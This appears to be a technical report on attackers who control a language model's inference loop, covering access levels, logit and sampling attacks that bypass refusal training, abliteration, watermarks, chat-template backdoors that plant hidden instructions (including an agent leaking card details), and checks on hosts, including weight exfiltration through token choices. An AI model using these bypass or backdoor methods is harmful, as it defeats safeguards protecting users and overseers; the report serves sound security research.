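# Adversaries who control a model's inference loop: attacks, surviving safety claims, and consequences for release and API design

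## The inference loop and the levels of access to it

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other content resembling the data it learned from. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training produces a file of weights, which separate code must load and run. This code repeatedly feeds the model an input, collects the scores it computes, and uses them to pick a small piece of output. It is called the inference loop because running a trained model is called inference.

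Most people use these models through a chat service, where the company that trained the model usually also runs the loop. But anyone with the weights can run their own loop, and customers who use a company's programming interface (API) can often adjust parts of the company's loop. Both can change the model's output without retraining it. How much of a developer's safety work survives this control matters when a company chooses which settings to offer customers. It matters even more when a company decides whether to publish weights, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

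### One token through the loop

Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of France. The loop first puts the question into a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and passes the model only their numbers in a fixed vocabulary.

The token numbers pass through the network's layers in order, a process called the forward pass. Each layer takes one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs a new one. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The last layer turns the final activation into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary.

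Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods, give the next step in general form. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_{<t}$ the tokens produced so far, and $s_\theta(v)$ the logit that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $v$. The probability that $v$ comes next is

$$p_\theta(v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{\exp s_\theta(v \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_{u} \exp s_\theta(u \mid y_{<t}, x)}$$

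where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This function, the softmax, makes every score positive and makes them add up to one. The sampler then picks a token. It may always take the likeliest (greedy decoding), or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature, which sharpens the distribution when it is below one and flattens it when it is above. The loop appends the chosen token to the text and runs the forward pass again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

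Only the differences between logits affect token probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. In a three-token vocabulary, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 3 to the last logit raises that token's probability from 9 to 67 percent without changing the model's weights.

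vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, has a designated place for such edits. According to its documentation page *Logits Processors*, the engine runs the model to get logits, then passes them to the sampler, which applies any "logits processors" (functions that alter the logits) before the softmax. One example on that page masks every token except the end marker after a certain number of steps, which forces the answer to stop. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, users can also load their own function when the engine starts, without modifying or recompiling the engine.

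Image diffusion models use a different loop, which starts from random noise. At each step, the network takes in the current noisy image, usually with a text description, and estimates the noise in it. The loop removes part of the estimated noise and repeats, often for tens of steps, until a picture remains. This process has points of control much like those above, although it has no tokens or logits. Whoever runs the loop chooses the starting noise and the number and size of the steps. They can also steer the unfinished image at every step towards a goal scored by a separate model, a technique called guidance.

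### What refusal training changes

After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the aim of this stage as bringing the model closer to human preferences and reducing harmful output. Refusal training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

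Refusal training changes a model's weights so that a harmful request produces logits that favour the opening words of a refusal. An ordinary inference loop then writes out that refusal. The training changes the probabilities but does not control what the loop does with them.

The tilt may also be concentrated at a few tokens, with most of the answer left to the model. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (2026) compared a model's next-token distributions before and after an attacker's intervention, in runs where the attack succeeded. The KL divergence between them, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ, was small at most positions and large at a few.

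### What the adversary can read and change

The adversary in this report is someone who can read or change part of the inference loop while the model is generating. Their level of access falls between those of two better-known kinds of attacker.

At the first level, the attacker has only a text box. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, the attacker submits a single prompt and sees a single response, but may rework the prompt's content, structure, ordering or representation. The benchmark assumes no access to weights, system prompts or safety classifiers and excludes multi-turn conversations, so a good result on it is evidence about the prompt interface.

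The other neighbouring level of access is fine-tuning, which trains the model further and so changes its weights. Fine-tuning requires training data and a backward pass, which computes gradients, or how the wanted result would respond to a small change in each number inside the model. *Activation Surgery* (2026) describes an adversary between the two levels, who has the weights, the runtime and the intermediate states, and alters the forward pass during generation but never updates a weight. The study excluded fine-tuning to see how far someone could get without much scientific knowledge, data or computing power.

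NIST's taxonomy of attacks lists four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of outside resources that the model takes in, and "model control", the ability to modify the model's parameters. It usefully distinguishes how much a customer with query access can change about generation (the temperature, or a bias added to chosen logits) from how much they can read from it (whether the answer comes with token probabilities, for instance). The list doesn't clearly cover someone who edits activations but leaves the weights frozen, because that person has far more than query access yet modifies no parameters.

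A finer division helps. An access level, as used from here on, is the set of points in the loop that a given party can read or change, and these are the points:

| Access | Power | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | Read output, change prompt | Send a request and see the answer |
| Sampling settings | Change | Choose the temperature or another rule for picking tokens |
| Prefill | Change | Write the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues |
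| Token probabilities | Read | See how likely the model made some or all candidate tokens |
| Logits | Change | Raise, lower or mask scores before the softmax |
| Activations | Read | Inspect the internal vectors |
| Activations | Change | Overwrite or add to those vectors during the forward pass, with or without gradients |
| Weights | Change | Alter the model itself, by fine-tuning or by direct editing |

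An attacker with access to gradients can compute which change to the activations would affect the output most. Without gradients, the attacker has to find a useful change by trial or by comparison, for instance by looking at how the activation vectors differ between two sets of prompts.

### Why the levels do not form a ladder

Reading and changing are separate powers, so a level in the table does not always include the ones above it. Let $R$ be the set of things a party can read and $W$ the set it can change. Party A has at least as much access as party B only if $R_A \supseteq R_B$ and $W_A \supseteq W_B$. For many pairs, neither party has at least as much access as the other.

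Fine-tuning services show most clearly that two kinds of access can differ without either being greater. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker who can only upload training data and observe the resulting model's output. This attacker can change the weights, the last entry in the table, but can't read them or the logits. A customer of a service that returns token probabilities but offers no training can read something this attacker can't, but can change only the prompt.

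Write access to the logits can also provide read access to the probabilities. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes how a customer who can bias logits, but sees only text, can recover the hidden probabilities. With the temperature at zero, the model always outputs its top token. For any other token $v$, the customer searches for the smallest bias $b_v$ that puts $v$ on top. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so finding the gap for every token gives the exact distribution: $p(v) = e^{-b_v} / \sum_u e^{-b_u}$, with a bias of zero for the original top token.

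An access level describes what an interface provides, but an ingenious attacker at the bottom of the scale can gain more control or information than that. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* introduces BlindBias, a method that gives attackers logit-style control through an interface that returns only sampled text, with no access to weights or probabilities. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, cites work in which attackers with ordinary API access cheaply recovered a service's sampling algorithm and its settings.

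Earlier taxonomies mostly borrow their terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between auditors with black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (limited internal information) and white-box access (everything, including weights and gradients). It adds a useful fourth level, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same black-, grey- and white-box terms to outside evaluators.

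The two schemes differ on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues mark it as impossible with grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, along with token probabilities and a choice of sampler, and require white-box access only for fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards). Both placements are defensible because a single scale is being used to rank two different powers, observing a model and changing it. Charnock and colleagues also class using a model version without harmlessness training and switching off the safety classifiers as black-box access, since neither reveals any internals. That makes sense for an evaluator, but a person intent on misuse who had such access would barely need an attack. For activations, Charnock and colleagues do separate the two powers, classing observation as grey-box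 access and modification as white-box access.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, describe white-box attacks as "a hierarchy of adversarial influence" that runs from gradient-optimised prompts, through logit manipulation, to fine-tuning. They link the growing effect to growing internal access. But by their own account, logit attacks need less access than gradient-based attacks, so the first two steps are out of order if the hierarchy ranks access. A gradient-based prompt attack reads deep into the model but changes only the prompt, while a logit attack reads and writes at one late point. The hierarchy makes sense as a ranking of how deep each attack's change goes, rather than how much access it needs.

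### Who holds which position

An API customer gets text and whatever else the provider exposes, and providers have withdrawn some settings over time. The user of an app built on the API typically has even less access. Verma and colleagues note that such apps usually insert the user's words into a prompt template and never show the underlying interface.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever does so holds every position in the table at once. *Activation Surgery* lists ordinary settings where this happens: personal workstations, self-hosted servers, customised runtimes, and research pipelines where engineers already log internal states. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out that a closed service can filter inputs and outputs, but a local user can disable such filters. An open-weight model therefore has to rely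 mainly on the safeguards trained into its weights.

A thief who copies the weight file from a developer's servers is in much the same position as a downloader, but may have more work to do because a stolen model may not come with a loop that runs it. The developer's outside filters stay on the developer's machines. This theft differs from "model extraction" through queries, which so far yields much less. NIST cites an attack on production language models that recovered the width of their internal vectors and one layer of weights, up to symmetries.

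The fourth party is a company that hosts a model for others. The host holds every position, and each customer holds whichever ones the host passes on. A host that lets customers edit logits freely can give them more control than the model's developer would have offered, even though the customers have no access to the weights. The host can also alter the loop, and its customers would have difficulty detecting this.

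Verma and colleagues instead sort adversaries into insiders, weak outsiders such as hobbyists and hackers, and state-level actors. They expected insiders and state-level actors to carry out most attacks that need white-box access to a model and its training data. That still seems right for closed models, but it does not hold for models with open weights. The attacks described in *Activation Surgery* need no training data, so a hobbyist with open weights and a suitable computer has all the access required.

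### Why the levels matter to someone who holds them all

Someone who downloads a model has every level of access, but the levels are still worth separating, partly because they take different amounts of effort and skill to use. Changing the temperature takes one number, prefilling takes a few words, and editing logits takes a short function. Changing activations takes some knowledge of which vectors to change and by how much, and fine-tuning requires data, hardware and time. An attacker will probably start with the easiest methods, and a developer who wants to know how many people could misuse a model has to know what those methods can achieve.

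The other reason is that a defence may cover one level and miss the next. Some developers and researchers have built safeguards into open-weight models that are meant to withstand fine-tuning by an attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested such models with two methods that involve no fine-tuning: prefilling and abliteration, which removes the internal direction associated with refusal. Both bypassed the safeguards and drew out harmful knowledge that was still in the model. The paper argues that attackers are likely to try these methods before fine-tuning, because they are efficient and need no gradients. As a partial remedy, it proposes including abliteration in the safety training itself, which reduced the success of both abliteration and fine-tuning attacks. A developer who claims that a model "resists tampering" should therefore state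 which kinds of tampering they tried.

### What "inference-time attack" has meant

Verma and colleagues classify attacks by the access they require. They define an inference-time attack as one by an attacker who has the weights, and therefore the activations, but lacks the computing budget to fine-tune. They put an API's sampling parameters and logit bias in another class, "direct attacks", which they treat as black-box.

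This definition leaves out partial control through an API. Adding 3 to a logit has the same effect on the next token whether a customer does it through a provider's setting or a downloader does it at home, yet the two fall into different classes. The definition also excludes an attacker who has the resources to fine-tune but finds a prefill quicker. The taxonomy is also somewhat inconsistent here, since attacks on decoding appear in both classes. Verma and colleagues offer a second, more technical test, that inference-time attacks alter only the forward pass while training-time attacks alter the backward pass too. This test is better because it depends on the model instead of the attacker's resources. It is still not quite enough, because the sampler acts after the forward pass, and an attacker can run a backward pass to choose an edit to the activations without changing any weight. Classifying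 attacks by what the attacker reads and changes avoids these problems.

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, use the same term in nearly the opposite sense. Their inference-time attacks go through the model's input interface and require no access to weights. With that in mind, their data give a rough picture of where research effort has gone. They took 932 papers on language-model security from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, used a language model to extract every attack mentioned, and sorted the results:

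| Category in Iyer and colleagues | Mentions | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 | 712 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside data) | 472 | 192 |
| Service disruption | 134 | 49 |
| Information disclosure | 101 | 55 |
| Decoding manipulation | 82 | 44 |

Decoding manipulation is the category closest to control of the loop. It includes forced and controlled decoding, activation steering and the removal of refusal directions. It accounts for only about 2 percent of the mentions in the table, but it has the highest share of newly introduced attacks, 41.5 percent compared with 21.9 percent for jailbreaking, so the area may be growing fast from a small base.

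The 2 percent figure is probably too low. Iyer and colleagues aimed to collect attacks made through the input interface, and kept white-box attacks as a borderline case because they were so prominent in the papers. The papers come from a single database with no published inclusion criteria, and the team found only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers from an independent survey in it. Still, jailbreaking leads by a factor of 35, so a great many papers would have to be missing to close the gap.

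Iyer and colleagues read the documentation of six public benchmarks and found that none evaluates attacks that work through a model's internals. These attacks include activation steering and logit suppression, along with some privacy attacks that have little to do with refusal. On one common set of harmful requests, Iyer and colleagues cite an attack success rate (the share of requests that yield a harmful answer) of 96 percent for a method that suppresses the logits of refusal words, against 69 percent for a well-known prompt attack that the benchmarks do include. Weak results therefore do not explain the omission, which they attribute partly to access, since a test that works only through prompts cannot reach a model's internals. For now, most measurements of what loop control achieves come from individual papers, each with its own models, requests and grader.

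## Filters, watermarks and templates that run outside the weights

Chat services guard against harmful answers partly through refusal training and partly through ordinary software around the model. People who run their own inference loop can leave that software out.

### Protections in the serving code

The most familiar of these protections is the system prompt, text that the service places before the user's words to tell the model how to behave. Many services also run classifiers, usually smaller models, that check each request before it reaches the main model, or each answer before it reaches the user, and block whatever looks harmful. An activation probe is a classifier that reads the main model's activations during the forward pass instead of reading text. Logs help staff find misuse that these checks missed, and account bans keep the same customer from trying again.

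Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show several such protections in one commercial API. Some refusals carry a category label, such as biology, and a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through an answer, as one would expect if classifiers check both the input and the output. Customers who use Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, must accept 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise. Since October, companies that resell access can tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can ban that customer without banning the reseller. Mythos has the same capabilities as Fable, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified.

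None of these measures changes the weights. A developer's statement that its service blocks requests about dangerous pathogens can be true and well tested without being evidence of what the same weights would do on another machine. An attack success rate measured through a service also reflects the model and its filters together, and a low rate may be mostly due to the filters. To make a claim about the weights, the developer has to measure with the filters off.

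Leaving out a classifier is also easier than overcoming refusal training, because the adversary doesn't have to find a method that works or risk getting worse answers. Without logs, the developer also loses the chance to learn that misuse took place.

### A watermark in the sampler

A text watermark leaves a statistical pattern in a model's output so that someone can later test whether the model probably wrote a given text, but it doesn't block any output. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) defines such a watermark by three parts: a secret key, a function that uses the key and the preceding tokens to alter how the loop picks the next token, and a detector that uses the key to report whether a text is watermarked.

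One simple design works as follows. Suppose the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$. The loop feeds the secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate $v$ into a pseudorandom function. This returns a number $r_v$ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The loop then picks the token with the largest $r_v^{1/p_v}$. The probability that it picks $v$ and that $r_v$ is at most $x$ is

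$$\Pr(v \text{ wins},\ r_v \le x) = \int_0^x \prod_{u \neq v} r^{p_u/p_v}\, dr = p_v\, x^{1/p_v}$$

Setting $x = 1$ shows that $v$ wins with probability $p_v$, exactly as in ordinary sampling, so a reader sees nothing unusual. But winning tokens tend to have high values of $r$: given that $v$ won, the average of $r_v$ is $1/(1+p_v)$, while in text from any other source it is one half. The detector recomputes $r$ for every token and checks whether the average is too far above one half to be due to chance. This requires the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt.

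If every token were an even choice between two candidates, the average would be two thirds. That is nearly six standard deviations above one half over 100 tokens, but less than two over 10. A token with probability 1 contributes no signal, since $1/(1+1)$ is one half. If only one token in five were an even choice and the rest had probability 1, matching the significance of 100 even choices would take about 2,500 tokens.

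On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would carry a watermark of this family. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the family to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and says Claude's version follows SynthID-Text, a more elaborate design from Google DeepMind. The key and a few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise depend on an ordinary random number. When Google served watermarked text to some users of its Gemini models, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

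Anthropic lists the weak spots that follow from the arithmetic: short passages, factual statements, most code, and proofreading, where nearly all the words are the user's own. A complete rewrite also removes the mark. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that another model without a watermark can do the rephrasing, though the text may suffer because the person removing the mark can't see which tokens carry it and has to change many.

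Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the watermark as applied "at the model level", which in context means that it appears in every product that serves the model, including those of cloud partners. But the watermark acts on the choice of token, so a copy of the weights in someone else's inference loop would produce unmarked text.

A customer without the weights can sometimes weaken the watermark too. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, now carried the watermark. But Sonnet 4.6 text might not carry it if the request set temperature, top_p or top_k to a non-default value. The last two settings limit the choice to the likeliest tokens. By early December, Anthropic listed six older models with this weakness. Part of the reason may be that a low temperature or a tight limit leaves few token choices for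 the watermark key to influence. But a high temperature leaves more, so there is probably an engineering reason too. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject requests that set these values at all.

The watermark is there because the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. A voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way to comply, and the European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final code, reports that signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

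The drafters found open-weight models harder to address. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft suggested encoding marks in these models' weights during training. The final version, as Freshfields notes, softened its requirements for model-level marking, a change that the technical evidence partly supports.

### Watermarks trained into open weights

Anyone with the weights can sample directly from the model's own probabilities, so a watermark for an open-weight model has to change those probabilities. Many methods start from a "green list". The key and the recent tokens select a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as green, and the loop adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token:

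$$\hat{s}(v) = s(v) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}\{v \in \text{green}\}$$

With $\delta = 2$, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the model has no preference between green and other tokens, the chance of a green token rises from 25 to 71 percent. The detector compares the share of green tokens with the quarter expected in unwatermarked text.

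A developer can move this pattern into the weights by training a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked probabilities, which is called distillation. Another method, GaussMark, adds a secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights. Gloaguen and colleagues applied both methods to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. They then made changes that downloaders commonly make and tested 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked text.

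| Change to the watermarked model | Passages detected: distilled green list | Passages detected: GaussMark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits each | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the original model | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |
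| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |

Compression preserves the watermark because it is designed to keep the model's output the same, whereas fine-tuning is not. More training on watermarked text helps the watermark survive fine-tuning somewhat. In the much smaller GPT-2, distilling on about 9 billion tokens instead of 40 million raised detection from 73 to 84 percent after 2,500 steps of further training on web text.

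Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, now looks more manageable. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, simulated a merge at every training step by blending the current weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_0$ to get $\theta_M = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$, with $\alpha$ drawn at random. They trained $\theta$ so that the blend would still produce the watermark. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Fine-tuning remained a problem, reducing detection from about 98 percent to 15–25 percent on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40 percent on other subjects.

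*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) embeds a watermark by editing $U$, the matrix that turns the final activation $h$ into logits. The developer releases $U + \Delta W$ instead, which adds $\Delta W h$ to the logits. This term approximates a green list that depends on the meaning of the text so far, so paraphrased sentences tend to get similar lists. The detector measures how much more likely a text is under the watermarked model than under the original.

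At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the detector caught 91 percent of Llama 2 7B passages and 79 percent of Mistral 7B passages after another model had paraphrased them. After the Llama model was fine-tuned on instructions, the detector caught all of its news-style passages but only 70 percent of its answers to instructions. That looks far better than the results of Scharff and colleagues, but the fine-tuning was probably gentler, since a distilled green list also kept 95 percent detection on news text in the same test. When Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned on web text to erase the mark, every watermark they tested weakened, though OpenStamp's weakened the least.

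OpenStamp also depends on a secret outside the released file, the original $U$. Anyone who has $U$ can subtract it from the released matrix and recover $\Delta W$, so the method can't mark a model whose original weights are already public.

Most of these tests measure accidental damage to the watermark. Someone who wants unmarked text can fine-tune the model, paraphrase its output, or use one of the many open-weight models that never had a watermark. A watermark in the weights therefore supports the claim that text from an unmodified model is usually traceable, which a watermark in the sampler can't support once the weights are public. With either kind, the absence of a watermark isn't good evidence that a person wrote the text.

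### Chat templates as a hidden way in

So far, the person running the loop has also wanted the output. But many people use a loop that someone else runs or has packaged, so they depend on code they rarely inspect. A host can insert instructions, swap the model for a cheaper one or add a steering vector. The host may also be a victim if the files it downloaded contain more than weights.

One such component is the template that formats the conversation, known as the chat template, which is itself a small program. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed open-weight models, the template travels in the same file as the weights, and the inference engine runs it on every request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied an attacker who downloads a model, edits only the template and uploads the result for others to use. If $T(m)$ is the prompt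 that the clean template produces from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \,\Vert\, T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is a hidden instruction placed ahead of everything else, in the position of a system prompt. Without the trigger, the two prompts are identical to the last character. The trigger can be an everyday phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway.

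The main experiment covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: clean or altered template, with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the altered template and the trigger together, average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 percent. In the other conditions it stayed within about two points of normal. A second instruction made models insert an attacker's web address into their answers. Its average success rate was 90 percent when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was hidden in a comment and 67 percent when it was encoded. Attack success on three of the models changed by less than 5 percent on average across four inference engines.

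Accuracy fell because the models followed a system prompt, so the important question is who could write that prompt. The result doesn't reveal a new weakness in the models. Fogel and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better were easier to exploit this way, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

The consequences are worse for agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the user's card details to the attacker's server in all four runs with the trigger, and still completed the purchase normally. In three runs without the trigger, it sent nothing. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61 percent of triggered episodes with Mistral-8B, 69 percent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. Caution seems to explain little of Qwen's lower figure, since in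 most of the failed attacks the model either reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

Standard defences against injected instructions did little to stop the attack, because they cover content from users, web pages and tools, while the template adds its text elsewhere. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 percent, but left the agent unable to complete any of its legitimate tasks.

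Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and later removed them. The site's scans for malware, unsafe file loading and known vulnerabilities did not flag them, because the template contains only ordinary conditional statements in plain text. The site hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, many of them compressed by volunteers rather than the original developers. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running such models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

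A backdoor in the template is readable, unlike one in the weights. A company can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the original developer's version. This works if an official version exists and the company expects no changes, but many organisations have good reasons to customise their templates, and each customisation would raise a false alarm. A scanner could look for templates that both test the user's words and add a new system instruction, although an attacker who expects the scanner can disguise both. A checksum of the weights alone would not detect the backdoor.

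The template can also hold safety instructions. When Fogel and colleagues put them in both the template and the system prompt, refusals of known jailbreak prompts rose by an average of 12.5 percent, and the models still answered every harmless question. These instructions are another protection in the serving code, so a downloader can easily delete them, just as an attacker can replace them.

### Checking what a host is running

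A customer who suspects a host of serving a different model can start with the outputs. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, survey the available methods, including a test that compares two sets of samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. With $k$ as a measure of similarity between two texts, $X$ and $X'$ as answers from the trusted copy, and $Y$ and $Y'$ as answers from the host, the test estimates

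$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

This value is zero when the two sources produce the same distribution of answers. The customer can estimate how large it would be by chance alone by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recomputing it each time.

The test needs no cooperation from the host, but it shows only that the outputs are similar on average across the test prompts, not that the stated model produced any particular answer. A host that recognises the test prompts can answer those honestly and treat other customers differently. The test would also miss an altered chat template unless a prompt contained the trigger, because without the trigger the host is running the stated model on the correct prompt.

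Recomputation checks individual answers. Many engines sample by adding a random number $g_v$, drawn from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), to the log-probability of each token and picking the largest total:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v\, (\log p_v + g_v)$$

A seed determines all these random numbers, so a verifier who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token an honest loop would have picked at every position. The verifier can do this by passing the finished text through the model once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change which token is picked, so the verifier scores how plausible each pick was instead of requiring an exact match. Rinberg and colleagues report that a method of this kind, developed concurrently, can almost perfectly tell a model compressed to 4 bits from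 the original within 300 tokens.

An attacker who controls a server can smuggle out a model's weights in normal-looking answers by using the next few bits of the weight file to choose among plausible tokens. The method resembles a watermark that carries a much longer message. Recomputing the answers exposes most of these choices, because the sampling seed should have determined each token. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this check cut the information an undetected attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. For an example model of one terabyte, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

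Recomputing outputs requires much more trust and cooperation than comparing samples. Outsiders can't recompute a closed model's output, so the developer or a trusted third party has to do it. The host must also be unable to choose the seed, because otherwise it could try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers, and every token would still pass the check. If the output has a secret watermark, the verifier also needs the key, because the key affects the random choice of tokens.

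In other methods, the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, and the verifier recomputes it from the text and compares the two. One version can detect 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest host could write any text, then run the real model over it and submit a matching fingerprint. Cryptographic proofs that the computation was correct would offer the strongest guarantee, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

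The prompt is the hardest part to check. If the verifier accepts the host's record of the model's input, an altered template can add a hidden instruction and the check will still pass, because the model did run correctly on the recorded input. To catch this, the verifier has to rebuild the prompt itself from the customer's messages and the official template. That is possible when the host promises to add nothing, but many services add a confidential system prompt, and their customers have no independent version to compare it with.

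## Changing how tokens are sampled

The sampler is the easiest part of the inference loop to change. A new sampler changes which of the model's possible answers appear, without adding knowledge to the model. It can therefore turn a refusal of a harmful request into an answer.

### The sampling settings

Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit $s(v)$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)/T}}$$

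In the earlier example, where $T = 1$, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The same logits give 87, 12 and 2 percent at $T = 0.5$, and 51, 31 and 19 percent at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, $\hat{v} = \arg\max_v s(v)$.

Two other common settings cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. If $S$ is the set that remains, the sampler draws from

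$$\tilde{p}(v) = \frac{p_T(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} p_T(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and never picks anything else. The settings interact. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 removes the third token at $T = 1$, because the first two already reach 91 percent, but keeps it at $T = 2$.

In repeated sampling, the user runs the whole loop many times on one prompt, with fresh random numbers each time, and keeps the answer they like best. This achieves almost nothing with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer each time except for variation caused by small rounding differences in the hardware.

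### A refusal rate describes a model and a sampler together

Suppose a model gives a refusal 60 percent of the probability at the first token and a compliant answer 40 percent. Greedy decoding refuses every time, while sampling at $T = 1$ complies four times in ten. For a set $B$ of harmful requests, weights $\theta$ and a sampler $\sigma$, the refusal rate is

$$r(\sigma) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{x \in B} \Pr_{y \sim (\theta, \sigma)}[\,y \text{ refuses } x\,]$$

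A developer who measures a model's safety only at the default settings has tested one value of the sampling settings $\sigma$. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues exposed weaknesses in the safety training of open-weight models by varying their decoding settings.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the 20 runs. Verdicts varied for 5 to 12 percent of requests even when the temperature was fixed at 0, partly because of rounding and partly because the model judging the answers was inconsistent. At temperature 1, they varied for 13 to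 24 percent.

These averages probably overstate how unstable refusals of dangerous requests are. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of copyright requests got unstable verdicts, compared with 22 percent of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent, so a higher temperature didn't simply make the models more compliant.

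Larsen recommends taking enough samples to find the majority verdict, from one at temperature 0 to ten when a test pools several temperatures. That suits a test of how a model usually behaves, but an adversary needs only one response that differs from the majority.

### The arithmetic of repetition

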